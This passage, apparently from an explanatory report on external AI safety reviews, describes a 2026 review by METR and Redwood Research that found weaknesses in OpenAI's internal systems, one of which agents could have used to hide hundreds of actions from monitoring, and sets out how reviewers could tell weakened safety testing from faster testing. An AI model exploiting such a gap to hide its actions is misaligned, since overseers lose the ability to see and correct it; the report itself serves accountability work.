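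In a 2026 pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, two outside organizations that evaluate AI safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

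Reviewers with that kind of access could also determine whether a developer's safety work became weaker after a rival's launch or only faster, which press reports don't show. They would need the list of tests the developer planned for a model, with dates, and the list of those it completed before release. For example, a developer that usually completed 38 out of 40 planned tests but only 25 in the weeks after a rival's launch would have weakened its safety work, whereas one that still completed 38 in half the time would only have sped it up.
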